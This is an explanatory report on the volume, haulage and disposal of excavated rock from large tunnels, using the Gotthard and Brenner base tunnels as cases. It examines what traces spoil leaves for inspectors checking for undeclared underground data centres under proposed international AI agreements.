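# Disposal of Excavated Rock from Large Tunnels and Caverns, and the Traces It Leaves

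## How much rock comes out and what it takes to move it

Spoil, which tunnellers also call muck, is the rock and soil that comes out of an excavation. Railways, hydroelectric schemes and mines produce it by the million tonnes, and planning them routinely includes finding a place for it. Spoil also matters for some proposed international agreements that would limit the training of AI models and require states to declare their large data centres. Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the largest sites, those with more computing power than 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, to be hard to hide.

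An undeclared data centre is a computing site that a state hides despite an agreement requiring it to report the site. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider a state more likely to hide one underground than on the seabed. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, could not rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Building underground means digging out rock and moving it elsewhere, so an inspector would want to know how much rock there is, how it is transported and how long it stays visible.

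### One rock, three volumes

Engineers measure the volume of excavated rock in three states. Bank volume is the space the rock filled in the ground before excavation. Loose volume is the space it fills once broken and piled without compaction. Placed volume is the space it fills after being spread and compacted at its final site. The swell factor is loose volume divided by bank volume, so a factor of 1.5 means the rock takes up 50% more space when loose than it did in the ground. Apart from water gained or lost, the mass hardly changes between states, so tonnes are a safer unit than cubic metres for totalling the rock from a project.

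According to the trade magazine Tunnels and Tunnelling, broken rock needs more room because the pieces no longer fit together and air fills the gaps. If the rock itself has no pores and air makes up a fraction *n* of the pile, the swell factor is 1/(1 − *n*), so a pile that is 41 per cent air has a swell factor of 1.7. Rollers and the weight of later layers push small pieces into the gaps and snap off corners, but they cannot restore the original fit. Fill that takes up 1.3 times its bank volume is still 23 per cent void. Clay, by contrast, has many small voids in the ground, so a roller can press it into less space than it first occupied.

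*Weight-Volume Relationships and Conversion Factors for Soils and Aggregates of Wisconsin* (Cetin, Bulduk and colleagues, 2023) combines published factors from handbooks and highway departments with results from its own soil tests. The table below includes these figures and those in *Bulking Factors for Expansion of Common Rock Materials*, a list from AusIMM, the Australasian mining institute. The lower end of the range for clay agrees with the factor of 1.22 implied by the densities for clay in its natural bed in Caterpillar's *Earthwork Volumes Reference Tables*.

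| Material | Loose ÷ bank (swell factor) | Placed ÷ bank, general tables and tests | Placed ÷ bank, Wisconsin and Tennessee highway guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 1.72–1.75 | 1.28–1.43 | 1.10–1.15 (igneous rock) |
| Limestone | 1.63–1.75 | 1.31–1.36 | 1.05–1.20 |
| Sandstone | 1.61–1.75 | 1.29–1.34 | 1.00–1.15 |
| Clay | 1.20–1.67 | 0.90–1.05 | – |

The narrow ranges for loose rock are less certain than they look. Three of the compiled sources, dated 1981, 1983 and 2022, give granite, limestone and sandstone a swell of exactly 72, 63 and 61 per cent, so the figures were probably copied from one old set rather than measured three times. The 1981 source also gives an average variation of 33 per cent either way for its swell figures, which for granite means a factor of about 1.48 to 1.96.

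Placed volumes are no more certain. Cetin and colleagues surveyed 26 state highway departments, and fewer than half said their design factors matched what they found after construction. An inspector who measures a compacted heap of 1.3 million cubic metres of granite would have to divide by a factor that could be anywhere from 1.10 to 1.43, which puts the size of the hole between 0.9 and 1.2 million bank cubic metres. That range is narrow enough to show that a builder declared only half the true volume, but too wide to prove that a single hidden room exists.

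Published totals can also mislead, because "cubic metres" may refer to any of the three volumes. Snowy Hydro's *Snowy 2.0 Main Works Spoil Management Plan* (2025), written for a hydroelectric scheme in Australia, notes that its figures are compacted volumes as placed. Many documents have no such note. *Main Aspects of Tunnel Muck Recycling* (Bellopede, Brusco and colleagues, 2011) gives 14 million cubic metres for the excavated rock from the planned Turin–Lyon rail tunnel, but doesn't specify which volume this is. With a swell factor of 1.7, the loose rock would occupy 23.8 million cubic metres if that is the bank volume, but if it is the loose volume, the bank volume is only 8.2 million.

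### Blasted rock and bored rock

The digging method affects how much the spoil swells and what it looks like. In drill and blast, crews drill holes in the rock face, load them with explosive and fire them. They then clear the broken rock, secure the new surface with bolts and sprayed concrete, and start again. The spoil is a mixture of blocks and fines (dust and sand-sized grains), and Snowy Hydro expects the average piece to be more than 100 mm across. A tunnel boring machine (TBM) works continuously, pressing a rotating head fitted with steel discs against the face. Each disc crushes the rock under its edge to dust, and the rock between neighbouring discs splits away in flat chips, so the spoil is finer than blasted rock.

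Bellopede and colleagues give TBM spoil a swell factor of 1.7 and blasted rock 1.5. The shape of the chips probably explains the higher figure for TBM spoil, outweighing the effect of its extra fines, which ought to fill some of the gaps. In the samples of bored rock that they tabulate, 65 to 89 per cent of the grains between 8 and 16 mm were not cubical, and voids made up 37 to 42 per cent of the volume. In alluvial gravel, 24 per cent of those grains were not cubical and voids made up 26 per cent. By the formula above, the swell factor is 1.58 to 1.73 for the chips and 1.35 for the gravel, so 1.7 is believable if a little high. The 1.5 for blasted rock is near the bottom of the range for granite. It would be prudent to allow 1.7 for both when sizing a storage yard outside a portal, the surface entrance of a tunnel.

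A hidden data hall would most likely produce blasted rock. TBMs cut only round tunnels and, according to Bellopede and colleagues, are economical on drives longer than about 5 km. Snowy Hydro uses them for its long tunnels but blasts out its power station caverns. Chips in a heap are good evidence of a bored tunnel, but angular blocks could as easily come from a quarry as from underground blasting. Contamination can help distinguish blasted tunnel or cavern spoil from quarry rock. *Muck Classification*, by Oggeri, Fenoglio and Vinai, describes spoil from reinforced ground that contains sprayed concrete, steel fibres and fibreglass, all of which are unlikely to come from a quarry.

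### Counting the loads

Three formulas cover most of the haulage arithmetic:

- loose volume = bank volume × swell factor
- loads = bank volume × density ÷ payload
- movements = 2 × loads

The density is that of the rock in the ground, and the payload is the weight one vehicle carries. A truck movement is a one-way trip, so each load counts as two movements, one arriving empty and one leaving full.

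The formula for loads assumes that weight sets the limit, but a vehicle can also run out of space. By AusIMM's figures, granite weighs 2.72 tonnes per cubic metre in the ground and 1.55 once broken, so 27 tonnes of it fill 17.4 cubic metres. A truck with a larger body reaches its permitted weight before it is full, so swell does not affect the number of trips. A truck with a smaller body fills up first, so the number of loads is the loose volume divided by the volume of the body, and it rises with swell. Broken sandstone is lighter, at 1.38 tonnes per cubic metre, so 27 tonnes of it need 19.6 cubic metres.

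### A million cubic metres

Suppose a cavern and its access tunnels have a bank volume of one million cubic metres, a round number chosen for easy arithmetic and not an estimate of what a data centre needs. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, the rock weighs 2.7 million tonnes. Moving it by road would take 100,000 truckloads of 27 tonnes, or 200,000 truck movements counting trips in both directions, which is 0.2 movements per bank cubic metre. Moving it by rail would take 2,000 trainloads of 1,350 tonnes.

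At a placed-to-bank ratio of 1.3, the rock becomes 1.3 million cubic metres of fill. Placed at a mean depth of 10 m, it covers 13 hectares, about eighteen football pitches. The ratio changes the area only slightly, from 11 hectares at 1.10 to just over 14 at 1.43. Depth has a far larger effect. At a ratio of 1.3, the fill covers 26 hectares at 5 m deep and 6.5 hectares at 20 m. A builder can therefore keep the footprint small by filling a deep hollow, but on a plain this would mean raising a conspicuous hill.

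Spread over 600 working days, the 100,000 loads come to 167 a day, or 333 movements. The table varies the assumptions.

| Case | Loads | Working days | Truck movements a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 t payload | 100,000 | 600 | 333 |
| 20 t payload | 135,000 | 600 | 450 |
| 40 t payload | 67,500 | 600 | 225 |
| 27 t payload, half the time | 100,000 | 300 | 667 |
| 27 t payload, twice the time | 100,000 | 1,200 | 167 |
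| 15 m³ body, swell factor 1.5 | 100,000 | 600 | 333 |
| 15 m³ body, swell factor 1.7 | 113,333 | 600 | 378 |

The last two rows show the effect of swell. With a swell factor of 1.5, a 15-cubic-metre truck body holds exactly 27 tonnes, so the truck reaches its volume and weight limits together. With a factor of 1.7, the same body is full at 23.8 tonnes, and the job takes 13 per cent more trips. Payload and duration have larger effects.

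Duration is also the easiest figure for a secretive builder to change. Snowy Hydro's plan provides for placing spoil 24 hours a day, every day of the year. On that schedule, 333 movements a day mean a truck passes every 4.3 minutes, compared with every 1.8 minutes in a ten-hour day. If the builder uses 40-tonne trucks and works round the clock for 1,200 days, the interval grows to about 13 minutes, which a busy quarry might also produce. But at 300 working days a year, 1,200 days is four years. The slower schedule avoids a burst of traffic that an observer would notice at once, but it allows four years in which somebody may notice something, and it leaves the same 13 hectares of fill.

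Builders can use some of the rock on site, but this only partly reduces the amount to be hauled away. Bellopede and colleagues describe a tunnel of 90 square metres in cross-section, in fairly poor ground, that takes 6 cubic metres of sprayed concrete and 40 of cast concrete per metre of length. They assume about 1 tonne of aggregate (crushed and graded stone) per cubic metre of sprayed concrete and 1.5 tonnes per cubic metre of cast concrete, which makes 66 tonnes per metre of tunnel. They give this figure as per kilometre, evidently by mistake. The same metre of tunnel yields 243 tonnes of spoil at the density used here. Even if all the spoil passed the quality tests for concrete, the lining would absorb only about 27 per cent of it, and some 73,000 of the 100,000 truckloads would still have to leave. A cavern in sound rock needs less concrete and would absorb less. Riviera, Bellopede and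 colleagues (2014), in *Performance-based Re-use of Tunnel Muck as Granular Material*, likewise report that in the Alps only small quantities of spoil are used on the site they came from.

### Trucks, trains, conveyors and barges

Removing the rock in the example over 600 days means moving 4,500 tonnes a day. The table compares four ways of doing this. The vehicle sizes are assumptions chosen to make the comparison easy, and real trains and barges vary widely.

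| Means | Capacity needed for 4,500 t a day | Fixed works | Visible activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucks | 167 loads of 27 t | Haul road and loading area | Constant traffic, dust, wear on public roads |
| Trains | 3 or 4 trains of 1,350 t | Track, sidings, loading yard, unloading point | Few trips, but long trains and a large yard |
| Conveyor | 225 t an hour for 20 hours | Belt line, supports, power supply, often a crusher | No vehicles; a long fixed structure with a growing pile at its end |
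| Barges | 3 barges of 1,500 t | Quay, loader, navigable water, unloading berth | Stockpile at the quay, moored barges, regular sailings |

Trucks need the least construction and leave the least behind when the work ends. They also bring the most people into contact with the job, since 167 loads a day requires dozens of drivers. The other three methods need more construction but create less traffic. A cover can hide the rock moving on a conveyor, but an observer can still trace the line of the belt from the portal to the dump. Where a railway or port already exists, the builder can use it, and a few more trains of stone among many may attract little notice.

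The slope of the tunnel affects how rock can be moved from the face to the surface. Tunnels and Tunnelling gives 3 per cent as the standard limit for rail haulage underground. Rubber-tyred vehicles normally manage 10 per cent and in some cases 20, but they need more ventilation and constant upkeep of the roadbed. For a cavern 200 m below its entrance, a 10 per cent ramp is 2 km long and a 3 per cent ramp almost 6.7 km, and every metre of ramp adds more spoil. Builders can avoid the ramp by tunnelling straight into a hillside or by installing a steep or vertical conveyor, though conveyors need a crusher for large blocks, and a fault at one point can stop the whole line. Pipelines can also carry fine spoil as slurry, mostly from TBMs designed for it, but the slurry then needs a separation plant on the surface.

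The space needed to handle the muck depends on the site. Tunneling Online's *Considerations for Rail-Based Muck Haulage in Tunneling* describes two American jobs. The Palisades Tunnel is less than a mile long, with a bore of about 29 feet (8.8 m), and its crew had to empty two full trains each time the machine advanced one stroke. They had space, so they laid several tracks on the surface and built a yard where the cars tip sideways. At Seattle's Ship Canal Tunnel, in the middle of the city, the cars tipped into a pit at the bottom of the shaft, and a gantry crane lifted the muck out with a clamshell bucket. A state that wanted to hide its yard could copy the Seattle arrangement or put a roof over a yard like the one at Palisades, but the spoil would still have to leave the site.

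Inspectors can also use records, at least where a builder adds secret rooms to a declared project. Snowy Hydro's contractor, for example, keeps run sheets with truck counts, log books and tip dockets for trucks that take spoil off the project. Where dockets give tonnes, an inspector can compare them with the volumes on the drawings using the rock's density, without needing a swell factor. An extra hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres would add 135,000 tonnes, or 5,000 truckloads, to the million-cubic-metre example. That is a 5 per cent discrepancy, and the densities in the 1981 table vary by an average of 10 per cent, so the inspector would have to weigh cores of the actual rock before drawing any conclusion. Even a firm surplus would show only that somebody dug more than they declared. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, caution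 that some detection methods may not by themselves distinguish a data centre from other underground construction, and a tally of rock has the same weakness.

### Where the rock can go

Once the rock is on its way, the builder has six main choices, and large projects usually combine several.

- A spoil heap is a pile on open ground, often close to the portal, which the builder either leaves as tipped or reshapes and plants.
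- A valley fill raises the floor of a valley, so that the rock takes the form of new, flatter ground.
- Placing rock in a lake or reservoir puts some or all of it under water.
- Old quarries, open pits and disused mines offer a hole that somebody else has already dug.
- Dispersal divides the spoil among many sites, which may lie far from the tunnel and from one another.
- Crushing turns sound rock into aggregate, which goes into the project's own concrete or to buyers who need stone for roads and embankments.

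## The Gotthard tunnels: rock crushed for concrete, sold and placed in a lake

Switzerland used five of these six methods on the Gotthard Base Tunnel, a pair of railway tubes that run 57 km under the Alps from Erstfeld in the north to Bodio in the south. Crews worked from both ends and from three access points between them, at Amsteg, Sedrun and Faido. AlpTransit Gotthard, the company that built the tunnel, kept control of the rock. According to Tunnels and Tunnelling, its managers expected a tunnelling contractor to treat disposal as a side issue. They could not accept that, because politicians had approved the tunnel on the understanding that it would disturb the narrow valleys as little as possible. They awarded separate contracts for the spoil and allowed only trains, conveyors and boats to carry it.

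### Twenty-five million tonnes or twenty-eight

The magazine puts the spoil at about 25 million tonnes, of which 11 million came out at Bodio, 8 million at Erstfeld and Amsteg together, 4 million at Sedrun and 2 million at Faido. AlpTransit Gotthard's *Projektkennzahlen Rohbau Gotthard-Basistunnel* (2009), a sheet of key figures, gives the same total. Later figures are higher. The Swiss Confederation (2015) gave 28.2 million tonnes, and *Rohstoffe aus dem Berg* (2016), a leaflet from the Swiss Academy of Engineering Sciences (SATW), gives 28 million. The gap is probably due to timing, since the boring machines were still running in 2009 and the lower figure must have been partly a forecast, but none of these publications explains the change. The difference of 3.2 million tonnes is equal to 1.2 million bank cubic metres, more than the volume of the whole cavern in the worked example above.

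The lengths and diameters on AlpTransit Gotthard's sheet allow a rough check of the mass of rock excavated. The estimate in the table is the combined length of both tubes multiplied by the area of the bore and by a rock density of 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre.

| Section | Length, both tubes | Rock from the tubes, calculated | Spoil reported at the section's exits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erstfeld and Amsteg | 37.0 km | 7.2 Mt | 8 Mt |
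| Sedrun | 18.3 km | 3.0–6.6 Mt | 4 Mt |
| Faido | 26.0 km | about 4.9 Mt | 2 Mt |
| Bodio | 30.8 km | 5.1–5.5 Mt | 11 Mt |

The tubes alone account for 20 to 24 million tonnes of rock. The sheet also implies almost 38 km of other tunnel, including access galleries and cross-passages, which would add about 4 million tonnes if their cross-sections average 40 square metres. That makes 24 to 28 million tonnes, so either published total could be right. Most of the uncertainty comes from Sedrun, where crews blasted bores between 8.8 and 13.1 m wide. An inspector would need surveyed cross-sections there before treating a surplus as suspicious.

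The rows for Faido and Bodio show that the Faido tubes yielded more than twice as much rock as came out at Faido. The rest went along the tunnel to Bodio, whose portal is about 15 km from the start of the Faido section. A pile of spoil at a portal is therefore poor evidence of where the digging took place, and a hidden hall could lie far from that portal.

Volumes are harder to reconcile than weights. Tunnels and Tunnelling pairs its 25 million tonnes with 13.3 million cubic metres, which gives a density of 1.9 tonnes per cubic metre. Solid granite and gneiss weigh about 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, so 13.3 million cannot be the volume of the rock before excavation. That volume must have been about 9.3 million cubic metres, or 10.4 million on the higher total weight. With the lower figure, the rock would have expanded by a factor of 1.44, which is too low for loose TBM chips and slightly too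 high for compacted granite. With the higher figure, the factor is 1.27, about right for compacted fill. The magazine may have matched a later volume with an earlier weight.

The contractors' figures can lead to large errors. STRABAG, which built the Erstfeld and Amsteg sections, gives 2.765 million cubic metres of excavated material. This is within 4 per cent of the volume calculated from the bores, so it is clearly a bank volume. For Sedrun, Implenia's *Sedrun tunnel, lot 360, AlpTransit, Gotthard Base Tunnel* gives a "total excavation volume" of 3.7 million cubic metres. Dividing the 4 million tonnes reported for Sedrun by this volume gives a density of 1.1 tonnes per cubic metre, which is lower than that of any loose rock in the earlier tables, so the two figures cannot describe the same material. An inspector who multiplied Implenia's figure by the density of solid rock would expect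 10 million tonnes from Sedrun and would look for 6 million tonnes that may never have existed.

### Where the rock went

Charly Simmen, AlpTransit's project manager for disposal, told Tunnels and Tunnelling that about 22 per cent of the spoil went back into the tunnels as aggregate. The magazine reported that disposal sites took 24 per cent and that 1 per cent, contaminated by oil spills and the like, went to landfill. That leaves 53 per cent, or some 13 million tonnes. A separate contractor, Oeko-Trans, moved most of this by train and supplied it to outside users. Much of it became road and railway embankments around Zurich, and some went to brickmakers.

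The 22 per cent is probably too high for the rock in the lining. It would be 5.5 million tonnes, or 2.4 tonnes for each of the 2.3 million cubic metres of concrete listed for the project in AlpTransit Gotthard's sheet. Concrete weighs that much with the cement and water included. At the 1.5 tonnes of aggregate per cubic metre assumed earlier, the concrete contains about 3.5 million tonnes of rock, or 14 per cent of the spoil. The higher figure may count everything that went into the crushers, including rock that became unusable dust. Haas et al. (2020) also give 22 per cent, but they take it from a 2004 publication, written years before the digging ended, so it may be an early estimate that was never updated.

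SATW says that slightly more than 30 per cent of the rock became sand and gravel for concrete, much of which went straight back into the tunnel. Thirty per cent of 28 million tonnes is 8.4 million, close to the 9 million that AlpTransit Gotthard classed as fit for concrete. The accounts agree if outside buyers took the rest.

Reuse rates need the same caution. The *Sustainability factsheet* (2015) on the project reports that builders recycled more than 90 per cent of the material, but that figure includes rock they put in a lake and in old pits. A state could truthfully declare 90 per cent reuse while most of its spoil sat in deposits that an inspector could measure.

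The largest land site was at Biasca, near the southern portal but in the next valley. Builders of the Gotthard motorway had dug a pit there in the 1980s, and refilling it restored the shape of the valley. AlpTransit first drove a 3.16 km tunnel through the hillside, just big enough for a conveyor, so that the rock could reach the site without trucks. Neither the magazine nor the sheet gives a tonnage for Biasca, but the shares give a range. Disposal sites took 6 million tonnes in all, of which 2.5 million went into Lake Uri, so Biasca, Faido, Sedrun and any smaller sites shared 3.5 million. If Biasca was the largest of all the sites, including the lake, it received between 2.5 and 3.5 million tonnes, which would make 1.2 to 1.7 million cubic metres of compacted fill.

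Lake Uri is the southern arm of Lake Lucerne, where the river Reuss flows in. For nearly a century dredgers had taken gravel from the lake bed, leaving channels and holes up to 50 m deep. Simmen told the magazine that the bed was slipping and eroding, which led to floods and endangered the road. Workers tipped the tunnel rock from barges into the dredged areas and built it up into embankments and small islands, which are now a nature reserve with a place to swim.

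At Sedrun the builders used spoil to fill a small side valley, making a platform for later housing, and to create a lake. Below Faido they refilled gravel pits. *Storage sites for tunnel excavation material* (2018) describes another permanent site, Chalchofen, where engineers had to investigate the ground, design the slopes and monitor their movement as they added rock. A large heap on a mountainside can slide, so builders would have a strong reason to survey it even if they wanted to avoid paperwork.

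### From chip to aggregate

Rock straight from a boring machine makes poor concrete. The machines at the Gotthard produced flat chips up to 400 mm long. Wyss (2024), in a talk to Swiss tunnellers, said that such material is usually too fine, too flaky and too rich in mica, and that its quality varies too much for crushed rock to supply all the sand in a mix. Flat grains lock against one another, so wet concrete flows badly and needs more water and cement. Their sharp corners also concentrate stress once the concrete has set.

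Contracts at the Gotthard required the tunnellers to crush the flakes underground to 150 mm or less before sending them to the portal, which also kept long pieces off the conveyors. Outside, a specialist contractor ran the rock through a series of crushers, each set finer than the last. The fragments were still angular, so four years of research by AlpTransit and the technical university in Zurich led to a machine called the Hurricane, in which the stones tumble through conical chambers and knock off one another's corners. Screens then sorted the grains into six sizes, from sand to large stones, and the concrete plants recombined them in fixed proportions.

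Washing removes dust that would keep the cement from bonding to the grains, but it also produces sludge, which the operator has to dry and dump. *The use of TBM spoil*, a set of slides by Thalmann, a materials specialist who worked on the Gotthard, recommends processing the rock dry where possible. A builder who wanted to hide the work would then have no settling ponds or discoloured water to conceal, although dry crushers and screens give off more dust.

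Laboratory tests determine which rock is worth processing. Geologists examine drill cores and surface samples years before the tunnel reaches the rock, and technicians test the spoil as it comes out. Thalmann's list of tests includes the following.

| Property | How the laboratory checks it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Squeeze a lump between two steel points until it splits | Weak stone breaks inside the concrete |
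| Mica | Identify and count the minerals under a microscope | Mica splits into thin sheets, takes up water and weakens the bond with cement |
| Grain shape | Measure the share of flat grains with slotted sieves | Flat grains make stiff, weak mixes |
| Alkali reaction | Cast the stone in mortar or concrete and see whether it expands | Some silica reacts with alkalis in cement to form a gel that swells and cracks the concrete |
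| Frost | Freeze and thaw the stone repeatedly | Porous stone crumbles in exposed structures |

Thalmann treats these tests as a first indication and gives more weight to whether the finished concrete meets its specification. A rock that fails one test can still be useful if the engineers change the cement or blend the rock with better stone. Even good granite becomes unsuitable if it arrives mixed with plastic, wood, sprayed concrete, steel fibres, oil, or nitrite and ammonium from explosives.

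AlpTransit Gotthard's sheet divides the excavated rock into three classes. Some 9 million tonnes, or 36 per cent, were fit for concrete, and another 15.9 million were fit only for fill and restoring land. The remaining 0.1 million tonnes, or 0.4 per cent, were sludge from the tunnel drives, which went to a special landfill. The sludge figure excludes waste that the crushing and washing plants produced later.

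Processing losses are much larger. If the 5.5 million tonnes that supposedly returned to the Gotthard were really the input to the crushers, and the concrete holds 3.5 million, then over a third was lost. This estimate is rough because it is inferred from two rounded figures. The Ceneri Base Tunnel, 15.4 km long and the next tunnel south on the same railway, had the same kinds of losses: sludge, polluted rock and unneeded grain sizes. According to the Swiss Confederation, crews there excavated 7.9 million tonnes of rock, almost all by blasting, and used 1.1 million cubic metres of concrete. At 1.5 tonnes of aggregate per cubic metre, that concrete could have taken at most 1.65 million tonnes, or 21 per cent of the rock. The rest had to go elsewhere, whatever its quality, and much of it went into a permanent deposit at Sigirino.

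Smaller projects can do this too. Thalmann gives the example of Les Farettes, a Swiss hydroelectric project that produced 135,000 tonnes of spoil and made 50,000 tonnes of aggregate from it. The hidden hall of 50,000 bank cubic metres considered earlier would also produce 135,000 tonnes of rock. If its builder reused the same share, 85,000 tonnes would remain, or about 3,100 truckloads. The Linth-Limmern pumped-storage scheme, high in the Swiss Alps, reused a larger share, turning 1 million of its 1.7 million tonnes into aggregate. It could use so much because it was building a concrete dam, and a data centre has no comparable need.

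### The second road tunnel

Since February 2025 two machines have been boring a second tube for the 16.9 km Gotthard road tunnel, between Göschenen in the north and Airolo in the south. The work will produce 7.4 million tonnes of rock. According to *Sustainable use of excavated material at the Gotthard*, by Implenia, the contractor on the northern half, 1.8 million tonnes will become building materials on site, 1.9 million will reshape the land and cover the motorway at Airolo, and 3.5 million will go into Lake Uri. That leaves 0.2 million tonnes for waste and rounding.

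Implenia's machine at Göschenen digs up to 8,700 tonnes of rock a day. Moving that in 27-tonne trucks would take 322 loads, or 644 truck movements, one every 2.2 minutes around the clock. *Die zweite Röhre des Gotthard-Strassentunnels* (Oppliger, 2025), a talk by the project's manager at the Swiss roads office, gives a bore 12.3 m wide and a top speed of 190 m a week. At 2.7 tonnes per cubic metre, that is 8,700 tonnes a day over a seven-day week. Anyone who knows a machine's diameter and rate of advance can work out how much rock should be leaving the portal.

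Actual progress has been slower. The northern machine advanced 250 m in October 2025 and had reached 2.5 km, according to the magazine *tunnel*. By the same arithmetic, that month's rock averaged 2,600 tonnes a day, or 96 truckloads, less than a third of the peak. The southern machine had run into shattered rock and cavities and was not due to restart until spring 2026. Anyone who took the traffic at the southern portal during that stoppage as typical would badly underestimate the tunnel's size. The Swiss Tunnel Congress' *2nd Bore Gotthard Road Tunnel, North*, a notice for a site visit in June 2026, still gives 7.4 million tonnes as the expected total.

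The disposal system needs large plant to cope with the peak. Oppliger shows a loading hall at Göschenen with ten silos of 1,000 tonnes each, enough to fill ten 950-tonne trains a day. *Aktuelle Erfahrungen im Gebiet der Materialbewirtschaftung aus Sicht Projektverfasser* (Inniger, 2024), a talk by one of the system's designers, adds an interim store for 400,000 tonnes. At the density of broken granite, that is 260,000 cubic metres, which would cover 2.6 hectares to a depth of 10 m. At Stalvedro, near Airolo, two gravel plants can make 20,000 tonnes of aggregate a week.

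The store is there because the trains to the lake cannot always carry rock away as fast as the machine produces it. At most seven trains run to the lakeside port of Flüelen each weekday, carrying 33,000 tonnes a week. At full speed the northern machine produces 61,000 tonnes a week. The other 28,000 must go south for processing or into the store, which would be full in about 14 weeks if none went south. At the machine's pace in October 2025, the trains could have taken all of the rock to the lake.

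According to the Swiss Tunnel Congress, the rock is sorted inside the tunnel, and conveyors then carry the rock for processing south through the Gotthard railway tunnel. Oppliger's slides, however, show it arriving at Airolo by train. At Flüelen, conveyors load the rest on to ships that carry up to 450 tonnes each. Since October 2024, these ships have left as often as every 15 minutes. The lake project began with a trial in spring 2023, when Seeschüttung Urnersee's *Startschuss für Probeschüttungen erfolgt* (2023) announced that about 100 trains would bring 100,000 tonnes of gneiss and granite in two months.

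Workers started building all this plant in autumn 2022 and had it running in autumn 2024, some months before the main machines started. Thalmann also allows at least two years for planning spoil management. Oppliger puts the cost of installing and dismantling the plant for spoil and logistics at 109 million Swiss francs, against 42 million for the works that make concrete and precast parts. An inspector who sees silos, sidings and crushers beside a mountain may therefore detect a large excavation before most of the rock has come out.

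A builder could hide some of this equipment underground. On the second road tunnel, engineers dug caverns for the concrete and precasting plants because avalanches threaten the valley, according to Implenia's *The second Gotthard Road Tunnel, a once-in-a-generation project*. A builder could hide a crusher the same way, but this would require more excavation. The trains, stockpile and deposits would be harder to put underground. AlpTransit Portal's *Riassunto rapporto di EIA*, the environmental study for the Ceneri tunnel, lists screens, crushers, conveyors, interim stores and the final deposit as sources of dust, and most of these are normally in the open.

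### What remains to find

The base tunnel's construction yards are mostly gone. According to the *Sustainability factsheet*, the builders returned land they had used temporarily to its original condition. Old satellite images may still show the crushers and stockpiles, but a visitor today would have to look for traces where the rock ended up.

| Destination | What an observer could still find | What only records can supply |
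|---|---|---|
| Tunnel lining | Local rock in the concrete, for anyone allowed to take a core | Amount of spoil used, date and mix |
| Embankments and other outside uses | Ordinary fill, scattered over many sites | Buyer, weight and origin |
| Pits at Biasca and Faido | Filled ground where old maps show a hole | Share of the fill that came from the tunnel |
| Sedrun | A lake and a level platform in a side valley | Tonnage and dates |
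| Lake Uri | Islands and shallows over former dredging holes | Separate tonnages for the rail and road tunnels |
| Landfill | Little that differs from other waste | Delivery dockets |

The deposits hold 6 million of the 25 million tonnes of rock, so an inspector who found them all and measured them perfectly would estimate the tunnel at a quarter of its true size. If the rock from the cavern of one million bank cubic metres were divided in the same shares, the fill would cover about 3 hectares instead of 13 at a depth of 10 m, so selling rock is an effective way to reduce the area of fill. The estimate would be closer for the second road tunnel, because the lake and Airolo will hold 5.4 of the 7.4 million tonnes.

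Selling the rock depends on having enough buyers. Inniger describes a bypass at Le Locle, in western Switzerland, where preparing one portal meant removing 780,000 tonnes of rock, about fifty times the previous annual production. He warns that finding uses for so much rock quickly costs money, even though the rock has value. The example cavern, at 2.7 million tonnes, would need a market over three times as large. A secretive builder could sell slowly from a stockpile, but the stockpile would stay visible for years. The builder could instead supply the state's own road and railway projects, but these would have to be under way nearby.

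Each sale also leaves records with people outside the tunnel. The railway has a record of the wagons it moved, Oeko-Trans of what it delivered, and the buyers of the weight they paid for. Swiss builders have to keep records as well. According to *Riciclaggio di materiale di scavo e di sgombero* (2021), guidance from the federal environment office (UFAM), the law requires builders to reuse clean spoil as fully as possible. The guidance also sets out a procedure for tunnel disposal plans. *Materials management at the Gotthard Base Tunnel* (2009) describes a system for approving concrete recipes, with continuous tests on the raw rock and the finished aggregate. An inspector could check these figures against the drawings, as with the tip dockets at Snowy 2.0.

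These comparisons depend on the records being kept by independent parties. If a private railway, a gravel merchant and a foreign buyer all hold copies, a forger would have to change every set. A state that runs the trains, the crushers and the building sites could alter all the records together, or enter the surplus as quarried stone. Cement is harder to disguise in this way, because a builder who makes aggregate from spoil must still bring in the cement. At about 300 kg per cubic metre, the base tunnel's concrete needed nearly 700,000 tonnes of cement. The suppliers' delivery records would provide a check on the size of the lining that does not depend on the spoil accounts.

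## The Brenner Base Tunnel: filling a side valley

The Brenner Base Tunnel, a 64 km railway tunnel between Innsbruck in Austria and Fortezza in Italy, passes through rock that is much harder to use in concrete than the Gotthard's granite and gneiss. In *Geological model of an alpine lateral valley*, Orsi, Burger and colleagues (2016) estimated that about 12 million cubic metres of the Austrian spoil could not serve as aggregate. BBT SE, the company building the tunnel, is placing most of it in a single valley. An inspector would therefore have one very large deposit to measure and few sales to trace.

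### Schist and phyllite

Much of the Austrian spoil is Bündner schist and Innsbruck quartz phyllite. *Errichtung und Überwachung hoher Böschungen von Tunnelausbruchdeponien beim Bau des Brenner Basistunnels* (Orsi, Rapp and Burger, 2016) reports that the schist went to the Padaster valley and the phyllite to Ahrental, just south of Innsbruck. Both rocks contain mica in parallel sheets, so they tend to split into flat pieces. The natural gravel in the Padaster valley, which comes mostly from phyllite and schist, also consists largely of plate-like or elongated stones. Laboratories looked for the same faults, mica and flat grains, at the Gotthard.

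The schist also contains pyrite, an iron sulphide that produces sulphuric acid when air and water reach it. The provincial permit for the Austrian dumps, Amt der Tiroler Landesregierung's *Teilbescheid über die Erteilung der abfallwirtschaftsrechtlichen Genehmigung für die fünf Deponien* (2009), warned that water draining from the spoil could attack concrete.

Some of the schist turned out to be usable. Murr, Cordes and colleagues describe a construction lot, E52, where the original plan was to dump the Bündner schist. Engineers sampled the rock, made and tested trial batches, and approved it for recycling within a few months. BBT SE also mixed schist into the concrete of a small chapel at the entrance to the Padaster valley. An inspector should not dismiss a claim of reuse just because the rock is schist, but could ask to see the trial mixes and test results.

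The capacities of the disposal sites, as given in BBT SE's *The Brenner Base Tunnel*, show how much the builder expected to dump.

| Disposal site | Country | Capacity, million m³ |
|---|---|---|
| Padastertal (the Padaster valley) | Austria | 7.7 |
| Ahrental | Austria | 2.7 |
| Ampass | Austria | 0.6 |
| Hinterrigger, with Unterplattner and Unterseeber | Italy | 4.6 |
| Genauen | Italy | 0.15 |

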